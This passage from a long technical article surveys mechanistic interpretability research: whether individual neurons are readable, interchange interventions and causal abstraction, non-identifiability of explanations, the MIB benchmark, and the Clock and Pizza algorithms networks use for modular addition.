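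Deciding what counts as one job was to a fair extent a judgment call, as Cammarata explains in a long footnote. The count depends on whether weak activations matter. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* at high activations, and at lower ones also to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. The count also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages are treated as one thing or two, and on the tool used. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until someone noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The software hadn't shown this pattern because it only analyzed the preceding text. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide and says that reviewers of a draft without any number felt lost.

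The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore hard to interpret as a trend, since the models, the tools and the standard all changed. "Related" can also be read broadly or narrowly. Cammarata's main explanation for neurons that look messy is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it detects step by step during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who has followed the neuron through training can see the connection, but a reader who wants to know what it contributes to a given sentence may still prefer to count three variables.

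### The cat-and-car neuron again

The case against superposition is stronger for image models, where Cammarata re-examined the original examples. Retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, but the same size and data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars turns out to detect a V shape. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), *推翻一切！* (2026), jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round shapes make its activation negative.

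Leiphone also reports that Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it from scratch. The ten neurons remained interpretable but became broader, so that one neuron for curves and rings took the place of ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, these neurons should have been hard to interpret.

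The most instructive example about algorithms is the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A car detector appeared to feed into a group of dog neurons, and Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues thought this stored the car signal where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. His team traced and cut connections and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera symmetrically, whether dogs or cars, and that the signal goes on to both dog and car circuits. Checking the connections corrected both the label and the account of the computation that it had supported for six years.

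This is roughly how Cammarata wants the field to work. For years, researchers trained sparse autoencoders to approximate an untangled version of a network, then studied the approximation. If neurons are readable as they are, researchers can instead study the network's own neurons and circuits, trace how data flows through them, and have AI agents test thousands of explanations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through those neurons.

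### Testing the neuron descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each MLP layer in this mixture-of-experts model consists of many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the most extreme few percent of its activations at either end.

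Tigges and colleagues next traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their analysis goes further than the audit because they define a mode partly by what the network does with the neuron's output, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate the neuron as secondary.

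AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions by giving them to a second model. Given only the description, this model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron token by token at high activations. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The second model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

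I would put more weight on the last two results than on the 95%, if only because random text is an easy contrast. Knowing that a neuron has something to do with Colorado is usually enough to rule out random text.

Scores for single neurons also don't measure how well the descriptions would work if they replaced every neuron at once, since errors in one layer would feed into the next.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), raises a related worry about which texts the descriptions have to handle. People want explanations of a model mainly for situations that nobody has tried yet, so the post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts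 the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

The research group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

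| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

They also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, when the count includes an expert that is always on. These results mean that explaining one prediction by the largest Gemma model, at this level of accuracy, would involve more than a quarter of a million neurons. They don't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai have yet to publish their planned test of the 90% figure.

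### Ninety percent and a hundredth of a percent

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises several criticisms collected by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) also reports Nanda's complaint that the essay's claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

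These critics are not hostile to the field. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* as a member of it, for a meeting that Goodfire helped to organise. Nanda, who told 80,000 Hours of being "a big convert to probes", clearly values reading variables. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where they can measure progress directly.

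The 90% and 0.01% figures can both be right if one is a share of variables and the other a share of the computation. In the earlier example with the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, a survey would count 100% of neurons as understood but would not show whether the network outputs the larger number or the smaller.

In a large model, the share of neurons labeled can be very different from the share of interactions understood. The 286,000 neurons that the biggest Gemma model needs for a token form about 41 billion pairs. If a researcher had a perfect label for every neuron and had worked out how four million pairs interact, that would cover 100% of the neurons but only about 0.01% of the pairs. Most pairs presumably matter very little, so the share of pairs is a poor measure of understanding, but the example shows how much the result can depend on whether one counts neurons or pairs.

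This way of reconciling the figures is an inference. Cammarata presents the dispute mainly as one about superposition, and Hilton's remark, as reported, doesn't specify what the 0.01% is a percentage of. But Hilton's work on networks small enough to check an explanation in full suggests that he sets a demanding standard. The two may also disagree about how good the neuron labels are, in which case agreeing on a denominator wouldn't settle the dispute. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

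Potts's objection is harder to reconcile with the essay, because Cammarata thinks readable neurons make the rest easier. They would at least spare researchers from training a second model and from the errors that come with it. The connections might still be difficult to interpret. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects the residual stream to use something like superposition, because it needs compression much more. Neurons in different layers communicate through that stream. A researcher could then label two neurons correctly and still misread the weight between them, as with the large but useless weight from "IN" to "utions".

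## Intervening on variables, and how many explanations survive

When the Othello researchers edited the board encoded in the network, the predicted moves changed to match. A more systematic version of that experiment can test a whole proposed algorithm. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. If they agree under every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

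### Swapping a variable between two inputs

For this test, the researcher has to write the algorithm as a causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that computes it from others. Their main example is a puzzle from research on animal cognition. An animal or child sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching objects or neither does. One algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the results. If the objects are numbers $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1, the algorithm is

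$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2]$, $B_2 = [x_3 = x_4]$, $C = [B_1 = B_2]$,

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that follows this algorithm. A simpler version for inputs of 0 and 1 uses the toy distance network three times. Its neurons are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ for one pair, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ for the other. Its output is the distance between $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_3 + h_4$, where 0 means "alike" and a positive output means "not alike". We can test whether $h_1$ and $h_2$ together encode $B_1$.

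An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records $h_1$ and $h_2$, then runs it on the base with those two neurons set to the recorded values. The researcher does the same to $B_1$ in the algorithm.

| Run | $B_1$, $B_2$ | Algorithm's answer | $(h_1, h_2)$, $(h_3, h_4)$ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | not alike | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
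| Source (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | not alike | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1 |
| Base with $B_1$ from the source | 0, 0 | alike | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 0 |

Both ordinary runs give "not alike", but the algorithm predicts that the mixed run will give "alike", and it does.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such predictions that come true:

$\mathrm{IIA} = \dfrac{1}{|D|} \displaystyle\sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\big]$

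Here $D$ is a set of base–source pairs $(b, s)$. $A_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer on $b$ when variable $X$ takes its value from $s$, and $N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)$ is the network's answer on $b$ when the activations $H$ come from $s$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise.

The example has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs. The proposed mapping has an IIA of 1. If the researcher wrongly assumes that $h_1$ alone encodes $B_1$, 168 of the 256 predictions are still correct, for a score of 0.66. Swapping nothing scores 0.5. A middling IIA is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

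If a probe finds a variable that later layers ignore, the variable's IIA will be no higher than if nothing were swapped. A high IIA shows both that the network uses the variable and what the variable affects, because the answer has to change exactly when the algorithm predicts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from arithmetic. If certain activations in a language model encode whether to carry the one, giving the model "17+25=" but replacing those activations with the ones from "30+47=" should make it answer 32 instead of 42.

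However, IIA compares only final answers. Like overwriting $m$ in the maximum-of-four network, the test can confirm that a network uses a variable without showing how the network carries out each step.

### Finding the right directions

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Let $p$ be 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, define $q$ the same way for the second pair, and suppose that two neurons hold $p + q$ and $q - p$. For a base with $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, they hold (1, 1). For a source with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, they hold (1, −1). Copying the first neuron from the source changes nothing, while copying the second changes both $p$ and $q$. To change only $p$, the researcher has to calculate $p$ and $q$ from the two neurons, replace $p$ with its value from the source, and convert back, which gives (2, 0). Apart from a change of scale, converting between the neurons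 and the variables is a rotation by 45 degrees.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions to give each variable.
2. Start from a random rotation of the layer's activations.
3. For a base and a source, rotate both activation vectors, copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
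4. Compare its answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to make agreement more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. After many rounds, measure IIA on pairs that the search has not used.

Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on networks trained on the pairs puzzle found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but that a rotation was enough to reveal the variables.

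### Counting the survivors in small networks

A perfect IIA is good evidence for an algorithm only if rival algorithms score worse. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own and then interprets its neurons. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for activations that match its variables under interchange interventions, as DAS does.

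Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Starting with circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, or about 536 each on average. Starting with algorithms, they tested only two ways to build XOR from simpler gates. Both fitted the network with an IIA of 1, through a total of 159 different mappings.

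Researchers can interpret one neuron as several different logic gates because its activation can take many values, while a gate outputs only 0 or 1. They have to choose a cut-off above which the activation counts as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.25 and an AND gate if it is 0.75.

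Some of the 45,543 interpretations probably differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar network, and the top two differ only at the output neuron. In one, the output neuron computes "not $P$", and in the other it computes "$Q$ and not $P$", where $P$ and $Q$ are the gates in the previous layer. These disagree only when $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs. But an interchange intervention could make both gates 0 by taking $P$ from one input and $Q$ from another, and this would rule out at least one of the two interpretations.

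The results for whole algorithms are harder to dismiss because those mappings had already passed the interchange test. In the similar network, the researchers tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four matched. The test therefore eliminated 52 candidates, far more than a probe could, but didn't narrow them down to one.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping. But training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks but also performs many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. In a larger network trained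 to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a researcher may use any reversible function to re-express a layer's activations before making the swap. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

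- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models in practice, but acknowledge that the ones about activations fail in some settings.

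An example from Geiger and colleagues helps show why the result holds. Imagine a different network for the pairs puzzle that computes only $D_1$, whether the objects in the first pair match, and $D_2$, the final answer. The network outputs $D_2$ and never uses $D_1$. A researcher can still define $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$, so that $B_2$ equals 1 when the second pair matches and 0 when it doesn't. To swap in a new $B_1$ while keeping $B_2$ the same, the researcher has to change $D_2$, the network's answer, to fit. So the network responds to every swap just as the three-step algorithm predicts, although the map has carried out the algorithm's last step. No rotation of $D_1$ and $D_2$ could produce $B_2$, for the same reason that a linear probe could not read the colour of an Othello disc from its owner and whose turn it was.

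In the general proof, each input produces distinct activations, so an unrestricted map can compute the value of any variable from them, much like a lookup table. The map can then turn each swap into activations that produce the required output.

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. On the pairs puzzle, linear maps fitted the algorithm much less well in a network's third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With flexible non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. These maps even reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

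They found the same in language models completing sentences about John and Mary, a task Sun and Toneva also used. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger of the four Pythia models they tested learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm almost perfectly with all four before the models had been trained.

The theorem doesn't cover those untrained models, since they can't do the task. Most likely, the map had learned to do the task itself, by setting activations to values that happened to produce the right name. An IIA of 100% then describes the map and the network together, and a researcher can't tell how much of the algorithm each contributes.

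Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that on a loose enough definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. A common reply was that the parts of the object must also cause one another's states in the way the program requires. The theorem poses a problem for that reply because interchange interventions already test causal relations.

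### Stricter rules for explanations

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, whereas a large non-linear map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such encodings. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps, but say they cannot formally justify this. They note that the IIA of even linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so linear maps may also do part of the task themselves.

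Linear maps would not solve the problem in the XOR networks. Several algorithms still scored 1 when the researchers swapped the activations of whole neurons without any rotation, which is stricter than DAS.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem's consequence. They grant that a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, because a researcher with the map can control the network's output as the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such claim explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody used to find the map. For instance, a child who solves the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing the two comparisons should also be able to solve it with arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions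 of a task. One alteration was to give a price in Turkish lira when asking whether it fell between two numbers.

In one test of this kind, Sutter and colleagues applied a non-linear map to sentences with names that were not in its training data, and the map's IIA was low. But the maps in their main experiments also worked on new examples that resembled the training examples. So the requirement is stricter the more the new inputs differ from the training examples, and a researcher has to decide how different they should be.

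One could also choose between explanations by other qualities, such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws on the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues" for choosing between rival explanations of a network. It finds that interpretability methods often neglect simplicity and unification, among others. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to give both the right output and intermediate values that closely match the network's activations at each layer. They argue that there is a single ideal explanation for a proposed explanation to match.

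Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations. In their networks, more than one candidate remained after they selected for the simplest or sparsest. They also question rejecting an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

### A network with two routes to its answer

In their dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues describe a tiny network that is a good test of these replies. It has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit explanation lists the neurons that matter, with the rest set to 0.

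| Explanation | $X = 0$ | $X = 1$ | $X = 0$, with $A$ set to 1 | $X = 0$, with $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The network itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the output correctly on ordinary inputs. Testing new inputs can't distinguish them, because the only possible inputs are 0 and 1. Restricting the maps doesn't help either, because each neuron already holds a plain copy of the input. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "$A$ and $B$", even though it is the only one that describes the whole network. Simplicity gives no reason to choose between the other two, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the neurons alike must rate the two explanations equally.

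Interventions do distinguish between these explanations. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 is an interchange intervention, with 1 as the source, and it refutes "$B$ only". Doing the same to $B$ refutes "$A$ only". More generally, if at least one explanation fits the network perfectly, adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit but never enlarge it. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, because a spare route might be active only in certain contexts and nobody has a list of those contexts.

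### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat explanations as statisticians treat estimates. Researchers would state which questions an explanation is supposed to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them instead of picking one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that evidence identifies a class of explanations rather than a single true one.

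Researchers should also report the uncertainty in IIA, which they usually give as a single number even though they estimate it from a sample of pairs and often from a search with a random starting point. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops "anytime-valid" tests for causal claims about networks. The error guarantees of these tests hold no matter when the researcher stops collecting data.

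Méloux and colleagues also turn the comparison with untrained networks into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to $n$ copies of the network with random weights, counts the number $k$ that score at least as high as the real one, and computes

$p = \dfrac{1 + k}{1 + n}$.

A small $p$ means that random networks rarely do as well. Twenty copies are enough to reach $p = 1/21$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

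They tried this with 100 random copies of BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the trained model was not significantly better than its random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it was significantly better only in the middle layers. The other layers may still hold the information, since the test measures only what the trained layers add.

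It would also catch the non-linear maps, because if the trained model and all its random copies have an IIA of 100%, then $k = n$ and $p = 1$. The test guards against finding an algorithm where there is none, but it can't distinguish between incompatible algorithms that both easily beat the random copies, as "$A$ only" and "$B$ only" could in the network with two routes.

### Separate scores for variables and circuits

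Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* to compare methods on the same models and tasks, which include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about John and Mary. It has two tracks, and neither requires entrants to work out what algorithm a model uses. In the variable track, the organisers supply the algorithm, and entrants find where a model encodes one of the algorithm's variables. The score is IIA for most tasks. In the circuit track, entrants rank a model's connections by importance, and the score measures how well the top-ranked connections reproduce the model's behaviour without the rest.

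In the variable track, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation vectors. DAS has an advantage because it uses the algorithm to construct its directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is fixed before anyone specifies the variable.

The circuit track compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right answer. With $m$ for the strength of that preference, a circuit's faithfulness is

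$f = \dfrac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$,

where "nothing" is the model with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. One of the track's two scores measures how far $f$ is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. For the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75, and several methods got down to 0.02 or 0.03. On harder science questions in a Llama model, the best method scored 0.18.

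*MIB* also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, to test whether each method finds the right connections. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should give 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. A method that measures the exact effect of each connection, one at a time, was among the best on GPT-2 but scored 0.28 here, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. The researchers suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. Although these scores come from different models, they suggest that success at reproducing behaviour does not reliably show that a method has found the right circuit.

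Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. Entrants improved the circuit scores, partly by combining several methods. The only team that entered the variable track made significant gains with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' results make such gains hard to interpret, since a more flexible map can raise IIA without revealing more about the model. However, the organisers kept a private test set, in which sentences like the one about John and Mary use names that entrants haven't seen. A gain there would mean more, because Sutter and colleagues' own non-linear map failed on new names.

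## Modular addition: the same variables and a disputed procedure

Modular addition, written $a + b \bmod p$, gives the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $p$. Clocks use $p = 12$, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and there are few enough inputs to check every one. Since 2023, researchers have largely agreed on which variables the networks use, but not on how the networks combine them.

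### Numbers as points on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with $p = 113$ on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer almost all the others correctly. They found that its embeddings place each number $n$ on several circles at once, at the points

$E_n = (\cos wn, \sin wn)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$.

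The frequency $k$ is the whole number of times the points go round the circle as $n$ counts from 0 to $p$. An ordinary clock has $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, so neighbouring hours are 30° apart. This network relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its starting variables are the cosine and sine of the angles for $a$ and $b$ at each frequency.

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues proposed adds the two angles using school trigonometry:

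$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$

$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$,

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. On a single circle the closest rival would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from all five circles, which agree only at the right answer.

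The evidence for this was unusually thorough. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, approximate the weights that turn the hidden layer into scores with an error below 0.55%. Along those directions, the hidden layer's activations follow $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, which explain 93% to 98% of the variance. Keeping only the ten directions halved the network's loss. Removing those ten and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

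For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing the real activations with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

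This leaves unexplained how the network multiplies $\cos wa$ by $\cos wb$, as the trigonometric formulas require. Weighted sums and ReLUs have no built-in way to multiply two variables. Nanda and colleagues showed that the hidden layer's activations contain the products, and attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together.

### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get from the circles to the scores. In the first, called Clock, attention multiplies one input's variables by the other's. It can do this because each token's vector is multiplied by its share of attention, which itself depends on the input. The scores are then $\cos w(a+b-c)$, as above.

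The other procedure, Pizza, needs only addition and absolute values. It starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction gives half the angle of the sum. Pizza then doubles the angle, which leads to the score

$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b-c)$.

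This is the Clock score multiplied by a scale between 0 and 1 that depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock face, for example:

| Inputs | Answer | Their angles | Angle of midpoint | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 90° and 150° | 120° | 0.87 |
| 9 and 11 | 8 | 270° and 330° | 300° | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 30° and 210° | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 60° and 240° | none | 0 |

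Doubling 120° gives 240°, the position of 8. Doubling 300° gives 600°, which is 240° again after a full turn. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle's interior, which is where the name comes from. A network can approximately double an angle without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. It can compute each absolute value with two ReLUs, as the toy distance network did.

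Pizza fails when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the procedure gives the same result for both pairs even though their answers differ. Other frequencies have to cover these pairs, but with 12 positions they can only narrow the answer to two candidates. At $k = 2$, the pair 1 and 7 has a scale of 1, but the correct answer, 8, falls on the same point as 2, so the two tie for first place. They also tie at every other frequency where the scale isn't 0.

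A prime $p$ avoids this because no two numbers are exactly opposite. Zhong and colleagues used $p = 59$, and one of their networks relied on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For inputs ten apart, the scale is 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but 0.93 at frequency 17.

### Telling them apart

To compare the procedures, Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with every attention share fixed at the same value. The second network can only add the two vectors before its hidden layer, so it can't be a Clock. They then devised two measures.

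Gradient symmetricity is how similarly the scores respond to small changes in $a$'s vector and in $b$'s. A network that uses only the sum $E_a + E_b$ must respond identically to both, so its gradient symmetricity is 100%. Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. It should be low for Pizza, whose scale is the same for every pair with the same difference, and high for Clock.

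| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as Pizza predicts, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

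The 75% is not even partial support for Clock, because a good fit to one formula means little until the other has been tested. Both formulas contain $\cos w(a+b-c)$, and the average of $|\cos|$ is $2/\pi$ while the average of $\cos^2$ is $1/2$, so each formula should explain $(2/\pi)^2 / (1/2) = 8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the other's variance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same 0.81 on artificial scores made from each formula.

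In a larger set of experiments, Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention shares with fixed ones in varying proportions. Networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the proportion of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks changed only at a higher proportion, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

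The design did not fully determine the result. After several tries, training a network with a width of 1,024 and ordinary attention produced a clear Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.16. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

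### How a hidden layer doubles an angle

Researchers already knew that Pizza's hidden layer takes in the midpoint and outputs $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, multiplied by the scale. But the weights didn't look much like the neat formula with two absolute values. Zhong and colleagues examined a simplified network in which 44 neurons with irregular-looking weights handled a single circle. They plotted the layer's combined output and saw that it closely followed a wave with twice the angle.

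Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that checking a layer on every input describes what it does without explaining how. They rewrote each neuron's weights as waves, each with a phase that says how far the wave is shifted. Leaving aside the scale, neuron $i$ has the activation

$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) + \phi_i)\big)$

and its weight to candidate answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc + 2\phi_i)$. So a neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. The phases of the neurons for one frequency are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. This makes their total contribution an approximation to an integral with an exact solution:

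$\displaystyle\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\big)\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$

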